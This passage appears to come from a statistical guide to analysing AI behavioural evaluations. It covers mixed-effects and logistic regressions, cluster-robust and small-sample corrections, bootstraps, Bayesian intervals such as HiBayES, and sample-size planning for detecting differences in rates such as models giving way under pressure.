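Fertility is the average number of pieces a model's software splits a word into, and it is higher in some languages than in others. In reasoning, accuracy was an estimated 5.1 points lower for a language one standard deviation higher in fertility, with a 90% interval from 11.2 points lower to 0.7 higher. The effect had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across models. The estimated average effect is well below zero, contrary to Uppadhyay and colleagues' claim that opposing effects cancel out to zero in the average. Its interval is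 wide partly because it is based on only seven models, and the effect differs this much between them. The `0 +` in the formula leaves out the intercept, which `(1 | model)` already provides.

The mixed-effects model has no term for the combination of AI model, benchmark and language. Each combination has only one observation, so its effect could not be distinguished from noise.

### Turn number and carry-over

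In long conversations, the rate may change from turn to turn. Adding the turn number gives each model its own trend:

score = β(model) + γ(model) × turn + u(conversation) + w(conversation) × turn + ε

`score ~ model * turn + (1 + turn | conversation)`

γ(model) is the average change per turn for one model, and w(conversation) allows some conversations to deteriorate faster than others. If a straight line is a poor description, `factor(turn)` estimates a separate average at every position.

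A random intercept makes all turns of a conversation equally correlated. To let the correlation fade with distance, the analyst can add an autoregressive term. This was not possible in lme4 itself before version 2.0-1, which appeared in March 2026. Following the syntax in lme4's *Covariance Structures*, the formula is

`score ~ model + factor(turn) + (1 | conversation) + ar1(0 + factor(turn) | conversation, hom = TRUE)`

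The first bracketed term is the stable difference between conversations, and the second is carry-over. Setting `hom = TRUE` gives the carry-over term the same variance at every turn. The correlation between turns then fades towards a stable level as turns get further apart, as described earlier. The residual ε is noise specific to each turn.

Separating stable differences between conversations from slowly fading carry-over between turns takes a lot of data. The demonstration in lme4's documentation uses 2,000 simulated groups of six measurements. With 50 conversations of eight turns, the two effects would be hard to tell apart. An evaluator who only wants the average rate can use the clustered standard error instead.

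### Yes/no scores

The regressions so far treat a score of 0 or 1 as an ordinary number. This works reasonably well for average rates in balanced designs, but it can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. It also assumes that scores have the same variance for all models, but a model with a 2% rate has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02, less than a tenth of the variance at 30%.

A logistic regression avoids both problems by modelling the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

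log[p/(1 − p)] = β(model) + u(conversation)

`glmer(score ~ model + (1 | conversation), family = binomial)`

There is no ε because the chance variation comes from the yes/no draw itself. The random-effect terms in the brackets are the same as in the earlier formulas.

The ICC now has two versions. One imagines that each reply has a hidden, continuous tendency to give way and scores 1 whenever this tendency exceeds zero. Within a conversation, the tendency follows a logistic distribution, which has variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29. If the conversations have variance σ² on the log-odds scale, the ICC of the hidden tendency is

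σ²/(σ² + π²/3)

With a conversation standard deviation of 1, it is 1/(1 + 3.29) = 0.23.

The ICC of the raw 0s and 1s is smaller because they record only whether the tendency exceeded zero, not by how much. With the same standard deviation of 1, this ICC also falls as the average rate drops from 50%, from about 0.17 at 50% to 0.16 at 30% and 0.06 at 5%. This happens because a given difference in log-odds changes the rates very little when nearly all conversations have rates close to zero.

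The design effect for an average rate is calculated from the raw ICC. With eight prompts per conversation and a rate of 5%, the raw ICC gives a design effect of 1.4, while the hidden-scale ICC would wrongly give 2.6. The invented evaluation's raw ICC of 0.21 at a rate of 30% corresponds to a conversation standard deviation of about 1.2 and a hidden-scale ICC of about 0.3.

The odds ratios from a logistic mixed-effects regression describe the effect within a given conversation, which can differ from the population-average effect. Suppose half of all conversations have a rate of 10% with gentle prompts and the other half have a rate of 50%. Firm prompts multiply the odds by 3 in every conversation, which raises the rates to 25% and 75%. The average rate rises from 30% to 50%, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 1 and the population-average odds ratio is 2.3.

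Both odds ratios are correct. The conditional ratio of 3 is the effect of firmness on the odds within a particular conversation, and the population-average ratio of 2.3 is its effect on the odds calculated from the overall rate. The gap between them grows with the variation between conversations, so two studies with the same population-average effect can report different conditional odds ratios. An ordinary logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors estimates the population-average ratio directly.

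The intercept has the same problem. With an average rate of 30% and a conversation standard deviation of 1.2, converting the intercept back to a rate gives about 25%, the rate in a typical conversation. To report the average rate, the analyst has to average the predicted rates over the distribution of conversations. Readers usually find the resulting percentages and percentage-point differences easier to understand than odds ratios.

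### Graded scores

Judges often give grades, such as "no flattery", "mild flattery" and "severe flattery". The grades have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. An ordinal regression models the odds of scoring above each grade k:

log[P(score > k)/P(score ≤ k)] = β(model) + u(conversation) − θ(k)

`clmm(score ~ model + (1 | conversation))`

The thresholds θ(k) set how common each grade is. The usual version assumes that a model's odds ratio is the same at every threshold. That assumption would be wrong for a safety method that stops severe flattery but leaves mild flattery unchanged.

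The documentation of vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, uses this regression on a capability test. Three models each answered 25 questions three times, and a judge marked the 225 answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. Claude Sonnet 4 had 1.73 times the odds of a better mark than GPT-4.1, with a 90% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. The formula has a random effect for the question but none for the combination of question and model, so it treats the three repeats as independent evidence about the difference between models. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

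### How many random effects to include

A design with several conditions and groupings allows many random slopes, and statisticians disagree about how many to include. In 2013, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily recommended the maximal regression, which has every random intercept and slope that the design allows. They advised simplifying it only if the software fails to reach a stable solution. Including every slope protects against the false positives that a missing one can cause.

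*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) showed that the protection can reduce power. Its simulated experiment had 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions. In one set of simulations, the effect of condition was the same for all people and items, so random slopes were unnecessary. The maximal regression then had a false-positive rate of 3.0% and detected a real effect of 25 milliseconds 36% of the time. A regression with only random intercepts had a false-positive rate of 5.1% and detected the effect 46% of the time.

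Matuschek and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the maximal regression and removing terms until the fit becomes significantly worse. They used a significance level of 20%, so a term needed only weak evidence to stay. When the slopes varied little, this procedure recovered much of the lost power and kept the false-positive rate close to the highest rate of the maximal regression. When the slopes varied a lot, it almost always kept the maximal regression.

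Leaving out slopes that matter is a more serious mistake than including unnecessary ones. Unnecessary slopes reduced power by about 9 points in this simulation, whereas leaving out slopes with a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds, the largest value simulated, would raise the false-positive rate of the same experiment to about 43%. Selecting slopes by significance is also riskier with few groups. With six models, a test may easily miss a slope that matters, and even the smaller experiment that Matuschek and colleagues simulated had 30 people and 10 items.

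For a behavioural evaluation, it seems best to keep the slope of the main condition for every group that the claim generalises over, regardless of the test result. For a claim about models in general, that means a slope for models. The analyst can first remove slopes for minor variables and correlations between random effects. The analyst can also fix the order of removal before seeing the data, as the infant study *ManyBabies 3* did. Its plan was to remove slopes for interactions first and random intercepts last.

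Complex regressions often produce a singular fit. According to lme4's *isSingular*, this means the estimates lie on the edge of what is possible, such as a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A variance can be estimated as zero even when the true variance is not. Suppose the effect of firmness in the invented evaluation had a standard deviation of 3 points across models. With only six models, lme4 would estimate it as zero about a third of the time, and the standard error of the average effect would come out as 1.6 points instead of 2.0.

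A singular fit can remove the correction for clustering. Mandujano Reyes simulated yes/no scores with weak clustering, and in the first version of his simulation, both variance estimates were zero. The regression therefore gave the same results as one that ignored the clusters. He switched to Miller's formula, which works directly from the scores.

lme4's documentation lists several remedies, including simpler regressions and Bayesian methods that keep the variances away from zero, but notes that there is no consensus on which to use. A reasonable first step is to remove the correlations by writing `diag(1 + firm | model)`. If the fit is still singular, the analyst can remove terms that the claim does not depend on and check whether the main result changes. If the zero variance belongs to a level that the claim does depend on, dropping the term would only hide the problem. Calculating one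 rate or one effect per model and analysing those values is safer.

### From design and claim to formula

The table assumes that each conversation has its own label. The same terms can be used in `glmer` with `family = binomial` for yes/no scores and in `clmm` for graded scores, provided the software supports them.

| Design | Claim | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations nested in models | These models | score ~ model + (1 \| conversation) |
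| Conversations nested in models | Models in general | score ~ 1 + (1 \| model) + (1 \| conversation) |
| Conversations nested in models of two kinds | The two kinds in general | score ~ kind + (1 \| model) + (1 \| conversation) |
| Same scripts for every model, one conversation per pairing | These models | score ~ model + (1 \| scenario) + (1 \| scenario:prompt) + (1 \| scenario:model) |
| Same scripts for every model, one conversation per pairing | Models in general | score ~ 1 + (1 \| model) + (1 \| scenario) + (1 \| scenario:prompt) + (1 \| scenario:model) |
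| Single prompts with repeats | These models | score ~ model + (1 \| prompt) + (1 \| prompt:model) |
| Questions in sampled clusters, one reply each | These models | score ~ model + (1 \| cluster) + (1 \| cluster:question) + (1 \| cluster:model) |
| Condition varies within nested conversations | Its effect on these models | score ~ model * condition + (1 + condition \| conversation) |
| Condition varies within nested conversations | Its effect on models in general | score ~ condition + (1 + condition \| model) + (1 + condition \| conversation) |
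| Condition assigned to whole nested conversations | Its effect on models in general | score ~ condition + (1 + condition \| model) + (1 \| conversation) |
| Long nested conversations | Trends in these models | score ~ model * turn + (1 + turn \| conversation) |

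## Which methods work with few conversations or few models?

Clustered standard errors and mixed-effects regressions estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the data. With only six models or ten long conversations, that estimate can be far from the true value. The usual formulas don't account for this error, so their confidence intervals are too narrow and they produce too many false positives. Several corrections exist, but none can replace the information that more models or conversations would provide.

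### Why the usual errors are too small

For a mean over G clusters of equal size, Miller's clustered variance is the sum of the squared distances between each cluster's average and the overall average, divided by G². The overall average comes from the same clusters, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does. As a result, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 5/6 with six clusters.

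The multiplier of 1.96 causes a larger error, because it is correct only if the standard error is known. With few clusters, the estimated standard error varies a lot from one sample to the next, and the samples in which it happens to be small produce false positives. The t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier. If the cluster averages follow a normal distribution, the false-positive rate of the uncorrected 5% test can be calculated exactly:

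| Clusters | False positives with the uncorrected error and 1.96 | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 |
| 11 | 9% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

These rates are for a simple mean with equal clusters, and regressions with unequal clusters can do worse. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) found in simulations that standard tests can produce too many false positives with 5 to 30 clusters. The paper's method, described below, reduced false-positive rates of 10% to the intended 5%.

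The ordinary cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. It draws whole clusters with replacement and uses the middle 95% of the resulting averages as its interval. With G clusters, the variance of these averages is also too small by a factor of (G − 1)/G. With three models, one resample in 27 contains only the lowest-scoring model, and another one in 27 contains only the highest-scoring model. Each makes up 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95%" interval always runs from the lowest of the three rates to the highest. If the rates of models are symmetrically distributed, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains it only 75% of the time.

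### Resampling at several levels

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR used a three-level bootstrap. Each resample draws task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. The tested model stays the same, so the interval describes how one model's result might vary with other tasks, not how results vary between models.

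With many clusters, a bootstrap that resamples every level tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. The average of each drawn cluster already contains the noise from the levels below, so resampling those levels counts some of that noise twice. For one model in the invented evaluation, resampling only its 50 conversations gives the correct standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Also resampling the prompts within each drawn conversation raises it to 3.9 points.

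With few clusters, the two errors can nearly cancel. For the average over models in general, resampling the six models alone gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. Resampling models, conversations and prompts gives 4.3, close to the correct value of 4.4. The interval is still too narrow, because the bootstrap extends it roughly 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 2.57.

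### One score per cluster

The simplest remedy is to average the scores in each cluster and apply an ordinary t-test to the averages. Suppose an evaluator can run only ten conversations with one model, and five of them, chosen at random, include an instruction to stand by correct answers. With the variances of the invented evaluation, a conversation's average has a variance of 0.042 + 0.1575/8 = 0.062, and the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 15.7 points. With 8 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.31, so the 95% interval extends 36 points on each side of the estimated difference.

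The t-test assumes that the cluster averages are independent and roughly normal. The scores within a cluster can have any correlation, since only their average enters the test. Lin notes that averaging is mathematically equivalent to a multilevel model when the clusters are of equal size, and he advises against rejecting averaging just because it is simple.

Averaging works badly for rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in only 5% of conversations, there is a 60% chance that it appears in none of ten conversations. Every average is then zero, and so is the standard error. The confidence interval from a t-test would have zero width and wrongly exclude any rate above zero.

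Averaging the replies within each conversation gives a conversation of 4 replies the same weight as one of 40, so the result is the rate for a typical conversation, which can differ from the rate per reply. If long conversations go wrong more often, the evaluator has to decide which rate the claim is about.

### Corrected cluster-robust errors

CR2, a correction proposed by the statisticians Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey, keeps the regression on individual replies and repairs its standard errors. It works as follows:

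1. Fit the regression and take each reply's residual, the difference between its score and the prediction.
2. Enlarge the residuals of each cluster to make up for the cluster's own influence on the fitted line. Clusters with more influence need a larger correction.
3. Compute the clustered standard error from the enlarged residuals.
4. Estimate how variable this standard error is, and choose the t distribution with matching variability. This last step is the Satterthwaite approximation.

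For a simple mean of equal clusters, CR2 with the Satterthwaite approximation multiplies the clustered variance by G/(G − 1) and uses G − 1 degrees of freedom, as the t-test on averages does. It is more useful in unbalanced designs. Suppose only two of 20 equally long conversations include the instruction. A t-test that assumes equal variances has 18 degrees of freedom, but CR2 with the Satterthwaite approximation has about 1.2, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the two conversations with the instruction, and two observations give a very poor estimate of their variance. The resulting interval is extremely wide, which is appropriate with so little evidence about the instruction.

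The enlargement in the second step depends on an assumed correlation between replies, which is often set to zero. CR2 usually works even when this assumption is wrong, but the degrees of freedom are approximate. CR2 also requires independent clusters, so two conversations from the same scenario would have to count as one cluster.

### Kenward-Roger for mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects regression estimates the variance components, then normally calculates standard errors as if those estimates were exact. The Kenward-Roger method increases the standard errors to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates, then finds the matching degrees of freedom for each effect. It requires restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the variances after allowing for the number of fixed effects. In R, lme4 doesn't report degrees of freedom, but add-on packages do. Lin's example code uses one of these,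 lmerTest, with the simpler Satterthwaite approximation.

In the invented evaluation, Kenward-Roger would normally give the same result as the t-test on the six model rates, with a standard error of 4.4 points and 5 degrees of freedom. It has an advantage over the t-test when models have different numbers of conversations or when scenarios are crossed with models, because there is then no single obvious way to average.

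The method assumes that the random effects and residuals are normal and that the regression contains all the necessary terms. It applies to linear regressions, so using it on 0/1 scores relies on averages over many replies being roughly normal. It is also unreliable when the software estimates a variance as zero. If the invented evaluation had only three models, the estimated variance between them would be zero about 10% of the time. In those cases, the correction would start from an estimate that omits most of the real uncertainty.

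### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron and colleagues proposed a bootstrap that keeps every cluster in every resample. To test whether a condition has an effect, the analyst does the following:

1. Calculate the t-value of the effect from the real data, with a clustered standard error.
2. Refit the regression without the effect, and keep its predictions and residuals.
3. For each cluster, toss a coin. Leave all the cluster's residuals unchanged for heads and reverse all their signs for tails.
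4. Add the residuals back to the predictions to create an artificial dataset in which the effect is absent, and calculate its t-value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-values at least as far from zero as the real one.

The artificial t-values vary partly because their standard errors vary, as the real t-value would in repeated studies, so the test doesn't rely on a threshold of 1.96. All residuals in a cluster change sign together, which preserves the correlation within the cluster.

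The method works best when clusters are similar and both conditions contain a reasonable number of them. If only a few clusters receive the condition, the version above almost never rejects, even when the effect is large, while a version that keeps the effect in step 2 rejects far too often. Very few clusters also means few patterns of signs. Six clusters have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and reversing every sign in a pattern changes only the sign of the result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. With five clusters it is 0.063, so no effect could be significant at the 5% level. Drawing the multipliers from six values instead of two creates more patterns but adds no information about the clusters.

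### Shuffling the assigned condition

If the evaluator assigned the condition at random, a permutation test can base its p-value on that random assignment. Suppose 25 of one model's 50 conversations received the instruction. The analyst calculates the observed difference, shuffles the "with" and "without" labels among the 50 whole conversations, and recalculates the difference. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the observed one.

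A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution or require an estimate of the ICC, but the analyst must shuffle the labels in the same way they were originally assigned. If one random decision covered all conversations from the same scenario, the analyst must shuffle whole scenarios. If the evaluator randomised separately within each model, the analyst must shuffle labels only within models. The null hypothesis is that the instruction made no difference to any conversation. If the instruction made some conversations better and others worse, a significant result would not necessarily mean that the average changed.

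Shuffling conversations within six models supports a conclusion about only those six. To draw a conclusion about models in general, the analyst can calculate one effect per model and flip the sign of each at random. This assumes that if the average effect were zero, positive and negative effects of the same size would be equally likely. In this simple case, flipping signs gives the same result as the wild cluster bootstrap.

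Studies need more models when the condition being tested applies to whole models. If a study compares three models that have a new safety method with three that don't, there are only 20 ways to assign the six models to the two groups. The p-value from a two-sided permutation test therefore cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.10, even if every model with the method behaves better than every model without it.

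| Models | Smallest p-value, condition assigned to half the models | Smallest p-value, both conditions tested in every model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Randomisation doesn't justify the test when nobody assigned the groups, as with open and closed models. A small p-value would then show that the groups differ, but not that releasing the weights caused the difference.

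### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are an alternative to mixed-effects logistic regression for yes/no scores. They estimate the population-average odds ratio, which was 2.3 in the earlier example where the odds ratio within each conversation was 3. GEE has no random effects. Instead, the analyst chooses a working correlation for turns in the same conversation, such as one that is equal for every pair of turns or one that weakens as turns get further apart. The software fits an ordinary logistic regression, estimates the correlation from its residuals, refits the regression with weights based on that correlation, and repeats until the results settle. It then calculates cluster-robust standard errors.

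The weights matter when conversations differ in length. With an ICC of 0.21, a conversation of 40 replies gets about 1.3 times the weight of one with 8 replies, because it contains only about 1.3 times as much information. An ordinary regression would give it five times the weight.

With many clusters, the estimates remain valid but become less precise if the working correlation is wrong, provided the model for the average rate is right. Missing turns can also bias the estimates. For example, if the simulated user stops as soon as the model gives way, the later turns come mainly from conversations in which the model held firm, and standard GEE would treat these conversations as typical.

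GEE relies on cluster-robust standard errors, so it has the same problem with few clusters and needs similar corrections. The usual software also accepts only one level of clustering. An evaluator would cluster by conversation for a claim about one model, and by model for a claim about models in general. Clustering by model gives the invented evaluation only six clusters, too few for GEE without a correction.

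### How many clusters are enough?

Rules of thumb for the minimum number of clusters range from 5 to 50. *GYROval* gives a standard minimum of about 50 and credits it to the econometricians Cameron and Miller. It also says that a nominal 5% test produces false positives 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models, but it cites no source for these rates. They are close to the 7% to 9% in the table above, which assumes equal clusters and normally distributed averages. The rates are therefore plausible for an uncorrected test, but they don't apply to every analysis of 11 to 20 models.

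Ranking language models does not require treating models as clusters, although *GYROval* claims it does. A ranking compares particular models, so the relevant sample is the scenarios they answered, and a study can rank 11 models if it has enough scenarios.

Lin suggests about 20 models for multilevel regressions and GEE. Below roughly 20 clusters, he recommends checking conventional cluster-robust errors against CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. With fewer than five models, he considers all clustered methods highly unreliable, so he advises describing only the tested models. He uses the cluster bootstrap as a sensitivity check, not as a remedy for few clusters. He cites simulations by Jackson (2020) in which corrected standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapping for test items grouped by passage.

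Lin also warns that no single cutoff works everywhere. He cites McNeish and Stapleton's 2016 work on clustered data and says the safe number of clusters depends on the quantity of interest, the ICC, the type of outcome and how equal the clusters are. The example with 20 conversations meets the rule of 20 but has only about 1.2 effective degrees of freedom, because just two conversations received the instruction.

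Separating validity from precision makes the different numbers easier to reconcile. Fifty clusters make the uncorrected method tolerable in a balanced design. A t-test on cluster averages can have the right false-positive rate with only three models if their rates are normally distributed. But three rates are too few to check this, and the interval for the invented evaluation would extend about 27 points on each side. Lin's advice to describe fewer than five models without generalising seems sensible.

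### Intervals for small yes/no datasets

Normal-theory intervals can miss the true value too often even when the observations are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew each true success rate at random between 0% and 100%, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 independent questions, the normal-theory 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

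The normal interval fails most clearly when every score is the same. If a model never misbehaves in 20 independent prompts, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each possible true rate, runs from 0% to 16%. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely gives almost the same answer. Both methods had close to the intended coverage in the simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for independent scores.

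They also simulated clustered questions. In these datasets, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate. A parameter d controls how similar the clusters are, and the ICC is 1/(1 + d). Their Bayesian method uses the same structure to analyse the scores:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of values for the overall rate and d from a prior, the distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data.
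2. Calculate how probable the observed number of successes in each cluster would be under each pair.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to these probabilities, and take the middle 95% of the overall rates.

Only this method reached the intended coverage at all sample sizes. Miller's clustered standard error with the multiplier of 1.96 did not. Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. However, they did not test a t-test on cluster averages, CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap in this setting, so the simulations are evidence against the uncorrected method but are not evidence against these corrected ones.

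The Bayesian method also had an advantage because the data came from the same distributions as its prior. In further tests, Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall success rate or fixed the rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, and the coverage remained close to the target. They did not vary the assumed strength of the clustering in these tests. Under their prior for d, the average ICC is about 0.6, and only about 2% of datasets would have an ICC as low as the 0.21 in the invented evaluation. With few conversations, the default prior would probably make the interval wider than necessary. An evaluator who expects weaker clustering should choose a prior that favours larger values of d.

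The paper's title advises against normal-theory methods below "a few hundred datapoints", but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no exact threshold. Even that rough guide can mislead in clustered evaluations if readers count each reply as a datapoint. The invented evaluation has 2,400 replies but only six models.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with several levels. An analyst writes a regression much like the mixed-effects models in the previous section and adds a prior for every average and standard deviation. The software then draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the priors and the data. The result for each quantity is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the draws. As in other mixed-effects models, the estimate for a group with little data moves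 towards the average of related groups.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES in three examples using two capability datasets. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with narrow intervals. Pooling all the answers would give an overall rate of 78%, because most questions were about reasoning. HiBayES instead placed the overall rate midway between the two domains, which reflects a choice to weight them equally. Averaging the two rates would have a similar effect.

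The second example used the same dataset to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks that supplied these questions. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, according to both HiBayES and ordinary t-tests.

The third example used the other dataset, which had 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Most tasks had success rates close to 0% or 100%, so a beta-binomial regression, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the data much better than an ordinary binomial one. Behavioural evaluations may also need a beta-binomial regression when a few prompts account for most of the misbehaviour.

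Luettgau and colleagues claim that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but their examples do not test this. The smallest benchmark in the first dataset had 257 questions, and the "low data" example had ten attempts per task and model within a very large dataset. They ran no simulation with known true values, so the paper provides no small-sample error rates. Sharing information between groups should help when the groups are similar, but how much it helps depends on the priors.

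One of their decision rules is particularly risky with little data. It treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose the first model in the invented design has 50 conversations and a rate of 30%, and the second has only five conversations and a rate of 40%. Their intervals would be about 23% to 37% and 18% to 62%. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could easily be 20 points worse. Claiming equivalence requires an interval for the *difference* that excludes every difference large enough to matter.

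### How the prior decides the answer with few models

With thousands of replies, the data usually outweigh the prior on one model's rate, but if there are only three models, the data do not outweigh the prior on the variation between models, because three rates provide little information about that variation.

HiBayES uses half-normal priors for the standard deviation between models, on the log-odds scale. A half-normal prior allows only positive values and makes smaller ones more likely. Its scale is 0.1 in the comparison of two models, 0.5 in the main GAIA regressions and 1 in a simpler GAIA regression. A scale of 0.1 implies a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2, so that a model one standard deviation more prone to a behaviour than average has at most about 1.2 times the average odds.

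The invented evaluation shows what these choices do. Its between-model standard deviation is about 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Suppose the observed rates centre on 30% and vary by as much as expected, with 50 conversations per model. An approximate calculation then gives these 95% intervals for the rate of a typical model:

| Prior scale for the variation between models | Three models | Six models |
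|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% to 37% | 25% to 36% |
| 0.5 | 18% to 46% | 21% to 41% |
| 1 | 14% to 54% | 20% to 43% |
| No prior (t interval) | 11% to 61% | 20% to 42% |

With three models, changing the scale from 0.1 to 1 makes the interval about three times as wide for the same data. With six models, scales of 0.5 and 1 give similar results, but a scale of 0.1 still halves the width. The intervals in the first row are narrow because they rely on the assumption that models hardly differ, and the observed rates contradict that assumption.

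Earlier evaluations can help choose the prior's scale. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a model one standard deviation more prone to an error had 3.9 times the average odds of making it, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 in log-odds. A prior scale of 0.1 would make such variation practically impossible, while a scale near 1 allows it but still makes enormous differences unlikely. With three to six models, the evaluator should also report the result under at least one narrower and one wider prior, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the data.

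## How many prompts, conversations and models are needed?

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the minimum detectable effect of a design is 2.8 standard errors. Planning a study reverses this calculation. The evaluator chooses the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and works out how many units bring the standard error down to δ/2.8. If one unit alone would give an estimate with variance V, n independent units give V/n, so the study needs

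n = 7.85 × V/δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated from the unrounded values. The results below are rounded up to whole units. The formula works only if n counts the units that the claim depends on. Those units are conversations if the claim is about the listed models, and models if it is about models in general.

### Two listed models

Suppose two models from the invented evaluation truly differ by 10 points, and each has its own conversations with T prompts. The average of one conversation has a variance of 0.042 + 0.1575/T. A difference between two models contains this variance twice, so each model needs

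n = 7.85 × 2 × (0.042 + 0.1575/T)/0.10² conversations

With one prompt per conversation, the bracket is 0.1995 and n is 313.2, which rounds up to 314 conversations per model. With eight prompts, the bracket is 0.0617 and n falls to 97. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term in the bracket. Without that term, n would be 7.85 × 2 × 0.042/0.01 = 65.9, so each model needs at least 66 conversations, however many prompts each conversation has.

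Getting close to this minimum takes many prompts per conversation. Seventy conversations would need 61 prompts each, and 66 would need more than 3,500 each. Even going from one prompt per conversation to eight raises the number of replies per model from 314 to 776 (97 conversations of eight prompts).

The design effect gives the same answer. The comparison needs 313.2 independent replies per model, and eight-prompt conversations have a design effect of 2.47, so it needs 313.2 × 2.47 = 775 clustered replies, or 97 conversations. This shortcut is useful with software that assumes independent items, such as the power function in *evalci*, which uses a normal approximation for two independent proportions. Its simulation mode accepts a correlation, but that correlation describes difficulty shared by the two models, not the similarity of replies within a conversation. The analyst still has to multiply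 the result by the design effect.

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of conversations needed, because δ is squared. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 1,253 conversations per model with one prompt each, 388 with eight prompts each, and at least 264 however many prompts each conversation has. The invented evaluation has only 50 conversations per model. It would detect a 10-point difference between two of its models 52% of the time, and its minimum detectable effect is about 14 points.

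These figures apply to a single planned comparison. Six models make 15 pairs, and dividing the 5% significance level among 15 tests raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.94. Detecting a 10-point difference then requires 176 eight-prompt conversations per model, up from 97.

Carry-over between turns also raises the number of conversations needed. If the within-conversation part of the score had a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, averaging over eight prompts would remove much less of the noise, and each model would need 144 conversations instead of 97. The minimum of 66 would stay the same, because this noise would still average out in very long conversations.

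### Shared scenarios and repeated prompts

Using the same scenarios for both models lowers the requirement. Suppose the conversation effects of the two models on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.6. Then 60% of the conversation variance cancels in the difference, leaving 0.4 × 0.042 = 0.0168:

n = 7.85 × 2 × (0.0168 + 0.1575/8)/0.10² = 57.3

58 shared scenarios of eight prompts give the same power as 97 separate conversations per model. The minimum also falls, from 66 to 27. The saving depends on the correlation. At 0.5, the value implied by the earlier example of shared scenarios, the design needs 64 scenarios.

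Miller gives a formula of the same kind for two models that answer the same independent questions, with repeats:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B))/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, the two σ² terms are the chance variation in each model's replies, and K is the number of repeats. In one example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no chance variation. Detecting a difference of 3 points then requires 969 questions, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new evaluation. However, his own assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, which would require 727 questions.

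A second example has 198 questions and a chance variance of 1/6 for each model. Miller calculates that going from one repeat to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6, because repeats don't reduce the ω²/198 term. Adding prompts to a conversation has a limited benefit for the same reason.

For clustered questions, Miller puts cluster-adjusted variances from an earlier dataset into the same formula. The formula gives the required number of questions, but that number is valid only if the new study adds whole clusters of about the same size as the old ones. An evaluator who reached it by writing more questions about the existing passages would have less power than planned.

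### Effects of a condition

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether firm prompts make one listed model give way more often than gentle ones. If each conversation contains four prompts of each kind and firmness has the same effect in all of them, the difference in rates within one conversation has a variance of 2 × 0.1575/4 = 0.079. Detecting an effect of 10 points then takes 62 conversations. If each conversation has only one kind of prompt, the differences between conversations no longer cancel, and the study needs 97 conversations of each kind, or 194 in total.

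For a claim about models in general, suppose the effect averages 10 points and has a standard deviation of 8 points across models. With unlimited conversations, the evaluator would know each model's own effect exactly, and the only remaining variance would be 0.08² = 0.0064:

M = 7.85 × 0.0064/0.10² = 5.02

This rounds up to six models, but the normal approximation overstates power with so few models. The exact calculation with the t distribution gives 69% power for six models, 79% for seven and 86% for eight, so the study needs eight models even with unlimited conversations.

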